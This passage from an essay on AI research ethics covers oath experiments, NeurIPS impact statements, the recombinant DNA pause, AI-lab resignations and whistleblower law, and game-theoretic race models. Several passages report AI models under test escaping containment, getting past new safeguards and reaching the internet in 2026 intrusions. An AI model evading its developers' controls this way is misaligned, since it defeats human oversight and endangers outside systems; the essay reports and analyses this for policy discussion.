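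Without a reminder, 46.3% of advisers favoured the loan, compared with 29.9% when the auditor began by asking what the banker's oath was for. Asking how the bank protected its customers' interests, without mentioning the oath, did not produce the same drop. All the advisers had sworn the oath, so the experiment shows the effect of being reminded of it, not of having taken it. The unprompted figure suggests that people can easily forget an oath they swore years ago. In an earlier survey of 800 bankers, two-thirds of those who had taken the oath did not feel bound by it, according to Dutch News' *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* (2016).

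An oath's wording also affects whether it changes behavior. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty* reports an experiment in which 21,506 British and American participants played a game where they could earn more money by evading taxes. Of the 21 oaths tested, 11 had no significant effect. The other ten raised honest payment by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The ACM experiment was far too small to detect improvements of that size.

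These results are encouraging for premise 2, but they may not carry over to AI researchers. An adviser who recommends a loan makes the decision himself and meets the person it will hurt, while a researcher who helps train a large model shares the decision with hundreds of colleagues and never meets most of the people it affects. Employers can also press researchers to decide differently.

### The NeurIPS impact statements

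AI researchers ran one large experiment of their own in 2020, when NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact on society, good and bad. The official guidance was brief and somewhat contradictory. The conference promised not to reject a paper solely because of its statement, but warned that it might reject papers on ethical grounds.

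For *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average statement was 169 words long. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, often with a phrase such as "not applicable", which the rules allowed for theoretical work. The share was 25% among theory papers and 2% among applications papers. Statements used synonyms of "positive" 4.6 times on average and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times, but Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure because an author can describe a benefit without using any such word. A separate survey found that most authors had spent less than two hours on their statements.

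The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a language model that preceded ChatGPT. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that analysis. So the requirement could lead to serious work when an organisation assigned people to do it.

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) examined a random sample of 300 statements. About a quarter discussed bias or fairness, a fifth privacy, and 6% effects on employment. The most frequent theme was efficiency, at 30%, which many authors treated as good in itself without explaining whom it would help. Some authors stated flatly that their work could do no harm. Others argued that they had only improved an existing method, so anyone who wanted to misuse the technology already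 could. Even if that is true of each paper, a thousand such papers together may still make new misuse possible.

Only 24% of the statements indicated who should act to prevent harm, and those named included policymakers and the companies that would eventually use the method. Nanayakkara and colleagues also concluded that most authors wrote their statements at the end of a project. By then they had already made the important design choices. An author could still have decided not to publish, or to work on something else next, but neither study could measure whether anyone did.

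NeurIPS dropped the separate statement in 2021, after authors asked for more guidance and flexibility. It was replaced by a checklist that included the question "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Any such discussion now counted toward the paper's page limit, although the conference allowed one extra page. Other venues adopted milder versions. *Atomist or Holist?* (2022) reports that a major computer vision conference "strongly encourages" its authors to discuss ethical consequences. The NeurIPS checklist was still in use in October 2025, when *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) criticized it for lacking a question about whether researchers had registered their planned analyses in advance.

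The statements made most authors write something about harm, which is more than machine learning papers usually contained. But the conference did not reward thoughtful statements or penalize careless ones, which Ashurst and colleagues identify as a central weakness.

### What medicine has and AI lacks

By 2019 at least 84 public and private initiatives had published principles for ethical AI, many of which resembled the principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argued that the resemblance was misleading, because medical principles are supported by four things that AI development lacked: a common aim backed by a duty to the patient, a long professional history, tested methods for putting principles into practice, and accountability. Some of these gaps have narrowed in the seven years since he made the argument.

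Doctors share the aim of making patients well, and the law gives them a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. Employees of an AI company owe their main duty to its shareholders, and this has changed little. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes designing AI assistants to act as fiduciaries for their users. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh the public interest alongside profit, but members of the public can't sue to enforce that. A duty to users would also be of limited help against the gravest risks, because the user may be the person seeking instructions for making a poison, while the people who need protection have no relationship with the company.

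Medical norms took centuries to develop, and scandals often forced the changes. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners. American rules on research followed the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. Mittelstadt wrote that no comparable events had yet turned AI's obligations into specific duties. The intrusions of summer 2026 could have that effect. They have already produced a fairly definite lesson, that developers should check a test's isolation and monitor the test as it runs. So far, companies have drawn that lesson for themselves, and no profession has required its members to follow it.

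The gap in methods has narrowed the most. Mittelstadt's examples were principles such as fairness and dignity, which people with different politics interpret differently, so a developer who promises fairness has promised little that is specific. Safety from catastrophe is less contested. Hardly anyone disputes that a model should not break into a stranger's computers, and developers can measure how often it does so in a simulation. They can also filter training data and monitor a model's reasoning. None of these methods is as well tested as a medical procedure, and a principle such as "keep the risk acceptably low" does not specify how low, but the problem has become more technical and less philosophical than it was in 2019.

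Individual accountability has barely changed. A medical board can stop a doctor from practising by revoking her licence, but a developer expelled from the ACM can keep training models because the work doesn't require membership. Mittelstadt proposed licensing the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with products such as facial recognition for the police, though he admitted that earlier schemes for licensing computing professionals had made little progress. He also warned against treating AI ethics as a matter of individual failings, since employers always constrain what developers can do. A licence would reduce employers' influence somewhat, because engineers would have something to lose by agreeing to a dangerous request as well as by refusing it.

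### The pause on recombinant DNA

People who believe that scientists can restrain themselves most often cite molecular biology in the 1970s. Researchers had learned to join DNA from different species, and some feared they would accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In April 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, met seven colleagues, including James Watson, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They wrote an open letter asking scientists everywhere to pause certain experiments until an international conference could assess the hazards. Time's *Doomsday* describes these experiments, which involved animal tumour viruses or would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

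Many scientists protested the pause in recombinant DNA research, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. *Time* mentions a partial precedent from 1939, when a handful of physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that Germany might use.

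The conference took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, where AI researchers drew up their own principles 42 years later. Between 134 and 150 scientists attended, depending on the account, along with some lawyers. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the estimated danger of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, had set up an advisory committee the previous October. The committee met in San Francisco immediately after the conference, and the NIH issued guidelines in 1976. The agency has revised them several times since, according to Citizendium's *Asilomar Conference*.

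Scientists observed the pause before any guidelines existed, so a norm alone held for some months. It probably helped that the pause had a definite end and that the people asking for it were leading experimenters in the field, who were giving up their own work too. The lasting arrangement depended on funding. The federal government funded most of this research, mainly through the NIH and the National Science Foundation, and the NIH made its guidelines a condition of its grants. A biologist who ignored them risked losing the money to run a laboratory. The guidelines were not a statute, but they gave the norm the kind of enforcement that the research on codes suggests it needs.

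AI research differs from the recombinant DNA research of the 1970s in size, money and secrecy. The leading experimenters of 1975 could fit into one conference centre, whereas NeurIPS alone accepted 1,898 papers in 2020, 39% of which had at least one author from industry. Biologists had commercial interests too. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and one of the inventors helped found Genentech in 1976. But the biotechnology industry grew up after the norms were in place, whereas the AI industry existed before there were norms for it. No public agency funds enough frontier training to set the terms. The pause and the guidelines together probably delayed the biologists by two or three years at most, which they could accept. A frontier developer that stopped alone for that long would fall far behind its competitors.

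Biologists needed to publish, and a paper describing a forbidden experiment would have exposed its author. Frontier AI developers keep much of their training secret, so outsiders tend to learn of a lapse only when a company discloses it or a victim notices.

The nearest AI equivalent of Berg's letter had little effect. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and tens of thousands of others signed it, but no leading company paused. Unlike Berg and his colleagues, most of the signers could not have stopped the work themselves.

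### Gene-edited babies and mirror life

Biology has also had a conspicuous failure. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. The organisers of an international summit had declared in 2015 that such an attempt would be irresponsible until there was better evidence of safety and broad agreement in society. Chinese guidelines also forbade it but set no clear penalties. Several American scientists had known about the plan, and some told He that they objected, but none spoke out publicly before the announcement.

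In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. It convicted him and two collaborators of practising medicine illegally, partly because none of them had a medical licence. An AI researcher could not face a similar charge where the law requires no licence. China later made it a specific crime to implant gene-edited embryos. The prison sentence may well deter others, but it came after the children were born, and they will carry the altered genes all their lives.

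The norm may still have deterred other scientists. Most of those with the necessary skills did not attempt what He Jiankui did, though it is hard to know how many would have tried without the norm. But when a single violation can do lasting harm, even a norm that nearly everyone follows may be too weak. Recombinant DNA research carried the same danger in principle, but its norm was easier to uphold because few researchers had much to gain from breaking it.

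In December 2024, 38 scientists tried to establish a norm against creating mirror bacteria before any existed. The molecules of these hypothetical organisms would be mirror images of those in all known life. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect mirror bacteria, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect them. The scientists feared the bacteria could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop them. Some of them had themselves been working towards mirror cells. Writing in *Science*, the group recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that this would be safe, and that funders refuse to support the attempt. Research on individual mirror molecules, which may make useful drugs, could continue.

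The scientists who called for restraint on mirror bacteria thought the organisms were probably at least a decade away. Restraint is easy at that stage because no company sells the organisms and few careers depend on them. Frontier AI models already earn their developers billions of dollars a year, so a researcher who asks for similar restraint is usually asking an employer to give up revenue.

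## What can a researcher do when the employer disagrees?

Most frontier AI research takes place inside companies, so the people best placed to notice a dangerous design choice are usually employees whose managers can overrule them. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation goes wrong, its members can leave, which he called exit, or object, which he called voice. A researcher at an AI company can exit by resigning, or use voice by arguing with her manager, organising her colleagues or reporting the company to a regulator.

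Managers listen more carefully to somebody who might leave, so a believable threat to resign gives an employee's objections more weight. But Hirschman also noticed that the people who care most about a problem tend to leave first, and they are the most likely to have objected. If all the worried researchers at an AI company resign, the company can continue the same project with less internal opposition.

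### What stops engineers from acting

For *It's About Power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues asked software engineers what ethical concerns they had and what they felt able to do about them. They surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21, across five continents. Participants named their own concerns, whereas earlier research had often started from a principle such as fairness and studied how engineers applied it. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their whole industry should exist, and included military uses, surveillance, privacy and advertising.

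Widder and colleagues found that engineers who recognised a problem often lacked the power to resolve it, even when they were in a fairly strong position. Some could not risk losing a salary or a visa, and employers' incentives worked against them. The study concluded that engineers need help building collective power as well as spotting ethical problems, but most ethics training only covers the latter.

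People who have had such a concern are probably more likely to answer a survey about it, so the study is better evidence of the obstacles engineers face than of how common those obstacles are. Frontier AI researchers also have more bargaining power than most engineers. *Global Software Engineering in the Age of GitHub and Zoom* (2021) argues that technology workers have power because they are scarce, and people who can train a frontier model are especially scarce. These researchers may still have a lot to lose, because AI companies pay them partly in shares that become theirs only over several years.

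### Resignations

In the first months of 2024, eight people known for their concerns about AI safety left OpenAI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. One was Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on how to control superintelligent systems. He said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and his team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of its total. OpenAI then closed the team and said it was integrating the team's work across its research.

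Some of those who left OpenAI continued their work at competitors. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* recounts that John Schulman, a co-founder who led OpenAI's alignment work, went to Anthropic, which earlier OpenAI safety staff had started. The earlier departures helped create a company with a stronger reputation for safety, but they also added a competitor to the AI race.

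Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly with advanced AI. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he put nearly $2 million of his vested shares at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate hearing that people who signed the agreement could not reveal that it existed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had not known about the threat to shares and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

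In June 2024, Kokotajlo, Saunders and 11 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks the signers feared were not yet illegal.

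Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 reached a much larger audience. Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) reports that he had joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and that he quit two months before his shares were due to vest. In a thread on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards superintelligence, and rejected the argument that they must keep accelerating because competitors will. Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he wanted the companies to coordinate, if necessary through a temporary ban on making models more capable.

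In Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Coxon says he is not a whistleblower because he revealed no company secrets and only said publicly what AI researchers discuss privately. Some of his colleagues' reactions support him. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put it at 70%. Both numbers are personal judgements, and they differ too widely for either to be much use as a forecast.

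Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Other critics see the resignation as part of a coordinated effort to win regulations that favour the biggest companies. Coxon says he decided on his own to leave and only then asked friends and safety advocates for advice.

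### Warnings inside OpenAI

Employees who stay can object to a decision while there is still time to change it. Months before the Hugging Face intrusion, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the company added no security measures. This account comes from DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a syndicated New York Times report based partly on messages the Times viewed. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them, but recognised "a need to move faster".

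OpenAI's own report on the intrusion makes the employees' account more credible. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* reports that the company found an internal team had noticed in late May, about six weeks before the attack, that models under test had reached the open internet. OpenAI conceded that early signals could have led to a quicker response. The two employees had also identified the right weakness, since OpenAI ran the tests without the monitors that could have raised the alarm before the breach.

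Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, the evaluation organisation that helped investigate the intrusion. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that a manager told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies adds that Balesni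 removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI says it did not dismiss the three researchers for raising safety concerns or speaking out. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". It also said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

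OpenAI has not published the details of the alleged violations, so outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both could be partly true. Researchers who work with an outside evaluator have to share sensitive material, and a company may enforce its rules more strictly against people who have become inconvenient. Even if OpenAI is entirely right, employees who don't know what the three did wrong may become more cautious about speaking to outsiders. Wang warned that her former colleagues would conclude they "could be next, without being told why". Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that the company had also dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch point out that hardly anyone can prove that a dismissal was retaliation, so the outcome of a dispute depends heavily on who has to prove what.

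### How California's law works

American employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, unless a specific law forbids it. California prohibits companies from punishing an employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to the government or a superior. SB 53, which the state legislature passed in September 2025, extends protection to some employees who report a danger that breaks no law.

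This extra protection applies only to a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that injures or kills someone. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that the definition probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but courts could read it more narrowly. Coxon, who worked on pretraining until a week before he resigned, might not have qualified as a covered employee for most of his career.

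The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines that as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways:

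- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user.

Covered employees can also report violations of SB 53's other requirements, and the older law protects the rest of the staff who report them.

A covered employee can take her concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. Large developers (more than $500 million in annual revenue) must also provide an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person who used it and quarterly updates to the company's directors. Journalists and outside evaluators are not on the list, so SB 53 would not protect Korbak's conversations with METR. It might protect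 warnings he gave his managers if he had reasonable cause to believe there was a catastrophic danger.

If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. She must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. Suppose a researcher reports a danger in March and the company dismisses her in April for sending a file to the wrong address. If she shows that the report played some part, the company must prove that it would have dismissed her over the file alone, perhaps by showing that it had dismissed others for the same mistake. The judge can also issue a temporary order to protect her before the case ends, and must consider whether the company's conduct would make her colleagues afraid to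 speak up.

### The late amendments

SB 53's whistleblower protections were broader until a few weeks before it became law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the removal of contractors from these protections among several changes made to satisfy the bill's opponents. This removal matters because AI companies often rely on contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, early drafts also protected board members and corporate officers, and amendments between 2 and 5 September narrowed the kinds of danger people could report.

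Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He argued that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly, and that companies had legitimate worries about trade secrets. That is a reasonable argument against protecting leaks to the press, but a weaker one against protecting reports to the attorney general, because SB 53 exempts those reports from public records requests.

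SB 53 protects a covered employee who reasonably believes that a catastrophe could happen, so San Francisco Public Press goes too far when it lists warnings given before any harm occurs as unprotected. The objection to the threshold is stronger, because an employee who foresees 30 deaths has no protection under the law unless the company has also broken the law. The two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring might not have met the threshold either, because they would have needed reason to expect a catastrophe, and a break-in at one company is much less than that.

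The Institute for Law & AI notes that the state can fine a company only $10,000 at most for each violation of the whistleblower rules, so a lawsuit is a more serious deterrent. SB 53 doesn't stop a company from making departing staff choose between keeping their shares and being free to criticise it publicly. Even a protected report may achieve little, since the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary of the reports, which should give the public its first indication of whether employees are using the law.

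### New York, Europe and Congress

New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. It covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if only one person is at risk.

In November 2025 the European Union's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, opened an online channel for anonymous reports of suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act. An EU directive protects whistleblowers from retaliation and was due to cover reports under the AI Act in August 2026. The directive covers contractors and, unlike SB 53, whistleblowers' relatives. It also shifts the burden of proof sooner than California does. Once an employee shows that she made a report and then suffered at work, the court presumes retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. The directive also protects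 people who go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act on a report.

The EU Whistleblower Directive covers breaches of EU law, so a researcher who fears a danger that the AI Act does not address may have no protection. Someone who works in San Francisco under a Californian contract probably can't rely on the directive to keep her job either, though she can still send information to the AI Office.

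The United States has no federal whistleblower law for AI. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. It would protect reports of a substantial and specific danger, without California's threshold of 50 deaths or injuries. According to congress.wiki's summary of the bill, a whistleblower could complain to the Department of Labor and go to federal court if the department did not act. She could get her job back with double her lost pay, and no contract could waive these rights. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, warns that the bill could leave out evaluators contracted to test frontier models and employees who report violations of state AI laws.

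Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) lists the bill as pending on 5 November. Congress began its last three weeks of scheduled work at the start of December, according to National Law Review's *Beltway Buzz, December 4, 2026* (2026). If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

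### Public attention and changed decisions

*Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how public interest in AI risk surged after Coxon resigned, then grew further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown within days. It is hard to tell how much Coxon influenced those executives, because the summer's intrusions had already alarmed them. Calling for a slowdown is also easier than carrying one out. Governments were not persuaded. President Trump said the only guardrail the country needed was a "strong and smart" president, and China dismissed the American executives' concerns as "fearmongering".

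Employees have changed a few specific decisions, most visibly at OpenAI, but their collective power makes AI safer only if most of them put safety first. Apart from the exit terms of 2024, the most dramatic case was Sam Altman's return. When the board dismissed him in November 2023, accusing him of misleading it, 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that he come back and the directors resign. They combined voice with a threat of exit, saying they might move to Microsoft, and Altman was back within days. Transformer reports that several of the employees most concerned about safety, including Kokotajlo and Leike, appear not to have signed.

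The best example of employees changing a safety decision by speaking up came in September 2026. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after one of them got past new safeguards and reached the internet. It then announced it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns its researchers had raised. By then the Hugging Face intrusion had become a public scandal, and ignoring those researchers would have been embarrassing as well as dangerous. Two employees who had raised a similar alarm months earlier had no scandal to support them. Premise 2 depends on designers prevailing before the harm occurs, when they have much less evidence to show their managers.

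Researchers' bargaining power also depends on how much their employers need them. If AI models take over more of the research, employers will find it easier to replace someone who resigns, and a threat to leave will be less effective.

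## Why would careful developers need binding rules?

A manager who overrules a worried researcher may be just as worried as she is. Common Dreams reports that Jacob Coxon, after leaving Anthropic, described a race in which even developers who fear the technology are afraid to slow down because a competitor could pull ahead. If he is right, companies could still cut corners even if premise 2 held for every designer in the industry. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can show when this happens and how strong a law must be to prevent it.

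### Two developers and a set of tests

Suppose two developers with rival models must each decide whether to finish safety tests before release. A developer that skips them reaches customers earlier. The table shows one developer's profit in hundreds of millions of dollars, using invented numbers.

| | The other tests | The other skips |
|---|---|---|
| **It tests** | 5 | 1 |
| **It skips** | 8 | 2 |

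Skipping earns a developer 8 instead of 5 if the other developer tests, and 2 instead of 1 if the other skips. Skipping therefore "dominates" testing, meaning it earns more whatever the rival does. Both developers skip and earn 2 each, although they would rather both have tested and earned 5. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same trap, in which every company invests less in safety than it would prefer and their relative positions stay much the same.

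Conscientious managers don't protect a company from a rival that skips tests. Suppose one company's managers dislike skipping tests so much that they would give up $400 million to avoid it. They will test whatever their rival does, because skipping would add only $300 million to their profit if the rival tests and $100 million if it doesn't. The rival skips and earns $800 million, while they earn $100 million. After a few such releases, the rival has far more money for computers and staff. A rule that forced the rival to test would raise the careful company's profit from $100 million to $500 million, so careful developers may have more to gain from binding rules than anyone else in the industry.

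Developers who expect to compete again can sometimes keep testing without a law. Each can test for as long as the other does, and stop for good once the other skips. A developer that skips first gains 3 once and then loses 3 in every later round, so skipping gives it no advantage if each round has at least an even chance of leading to another. This works only if each developer can see what the other is doing and no single release is valuable enough to end the race. Frontier developers hide a good deal, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a moderate pace.

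### How large must a fine be?

A law can change the numbers in the table. If F is the fine for skipping the tests and q is the probability that a regulator notices and imposes it, skipping costs qF on average. Against a rival that tests, skipping now earns 8 - qF, which is less than the 5 from testing if qF exceeds 3. Against a rival that skips, it earns 2 - qF, which is less than the 1 from testing if qF exceeds 1. Testing is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does when qF exceeds 3. If the regulator catches one lapse in four, the fine must be more than 12 units, or $1.2 billion.

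A smaller fine can lead one developer to test while the other skips testing and profits from it. If qF is 2, a developer that skips while the other tests still earns 6, more than the 5 it would earn by testing too. But if both skip, they earn nothing, so each does better by doing the opposite of the other.

The regulator can also deter lapses by catching more of them instead of raising the fine. If it catches three quarters of them (q = 0.75), any fine over $400 million is enough. Fining developers that did test weakens deterrence, because a developer that may be fined anyway has less reason to test. If the regulator catches a quarter of lapses but also wrongly fines one honest tester in twenty, testing lowers the chance of a fine by only 20 percentage points, and the fine must exceed $1.5 billion.

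California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, or 0.01 in the table's units. Even a developer certain to pay the maximum once would give up only $1 million to gain $300 million. The EU's AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or $1.2 billion for a developer with a turnover of $40 billion. The largest developers are about that size. Willison (2026) relays Financial Times figures for annualised revenue in the summer of 2026 of over $40 billion for OpenAI and up to $65 billion for Anthropic. Annualised revenue scales a recent period's sales up to a full year, so the turnover on which a regulator would base a fine is probably lower.

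The European percentage fine is a weaker deterrent if the gain from skipping also grows with the company. With one lapse in four caught, a 3% fine deters only gains smaller than 0.75% of annual turnover, which is less than three days' sales. A developer might easily expect to gain more than that by beating a rival to market by a month. Besides imposing fines, a regulator may be able to order a model off the market. The $300 million gain is invented, but California's cap is so low that the gain would have to be several hundred times smaller for a single fine to matter.

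### Racing to the Precipice

In the table, a developer either tests or doesn't. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI in which each team chooses any level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its level of safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

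A disaster is worth 0 to everybody, and a safe victory is worth 1 to the winner. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 - e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on how far ahead it is. Suppose its lead over the runner-up is 0.2. The runner-up could still win by choosing a level of safety slightly more than 0.2 below the leader's. With e at 0.5 and the leader's safety at 0.4, the runner-up would get 0.2 from winning this way and the same amount, 0.5 × 0.4, from letting the leader win, so it has no reason to try. Any higher level of safety would give the runner-up a reason to compete, so the leader chooses 0.4 and accepts a 60% chance of disaster. In general, the highest level of safety the leader can choose without giving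 the runner-up that reason is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With the same lead, the chance of disaster rises to 80% if e is 1 and falls to zero if e is 0.2.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on these payoffs to study a promise by developers to share enormous profits. Sharing the prize would make losing less painful, which has much the same effect as reducing enmity.

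The race becomes more dangerous when there are more teams, especially if taking risks matters more than skill, and when teams have more information. Take two teams at full enmity, with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose a safety level of 0.5. If everyone's capability is public, the winner's average safety falls to about 0.33, because teams that discover they are nearly level give up almost all their precautions. With three teams, the level is about 0.33 when capabilities are unknown and about 0.25 when they are public. Information has this effect because the teams have no agreement and use it to race harder. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder because teams have an agreement and need information to check that the others are keeping their word.

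Some evidence suggests that people respond to competition this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development in a race of at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. It compared how the level of risk, the players' attitudes to risk and their position in the race affected their choices. As its title indicates, falling behind drove unsafe choices. Players in an experiment have much less at stake than a company, but if companies behave similarly, the developers who most need a binding rule are those trying to catch up, and promises from the leaders will do little to restrain them.

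### When regulation does harm

Rules can also make a race worse. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two developers working through a series of steps towards a large prize. A developer that ignores safety works faster but may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains. Developers in the model tend to copy whichever competitors are doing well instead of calculating the best strategy, so successful habits spread.

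Suppose careless developers work 1.5 times as fast as careful ones. The table shows a developer's average gain over time, on a scale where half the prize at the careful pace equals 1. It leaves out minor costs and income. A careful developer that races a careless one gets almost nothing.

| Chance of disaster | Both careful | Both careless | Careless against careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
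| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.3 |

At 0.6, the developers are in the same trap as before. Both would be better off if both were careful, but a careless developer outcompetes a careful one, so carelessness spreads. At 0.9, carelessness is so dangerous that developers avoid it even without a law. At 0.2, careless developers do better as a group, and a rule that forced them all to be careful would reduce their gains from 1.2 to 1.

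For any speed s, the trap lies between disaster risks of 1 - 1/s and 1 - 1/(3s), or 0.33 and 0.78 here. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation improves welfare only inside that range. Adding teams widens the range until developers don't reliably restrain themselves at any level of risk, because one careless team is enough to win the race. In a long race, where income along the way matters more than the distant prize, careful developers usually prevail. Strict monitoring can then stop developers from taking risks that would have been worthwhile.

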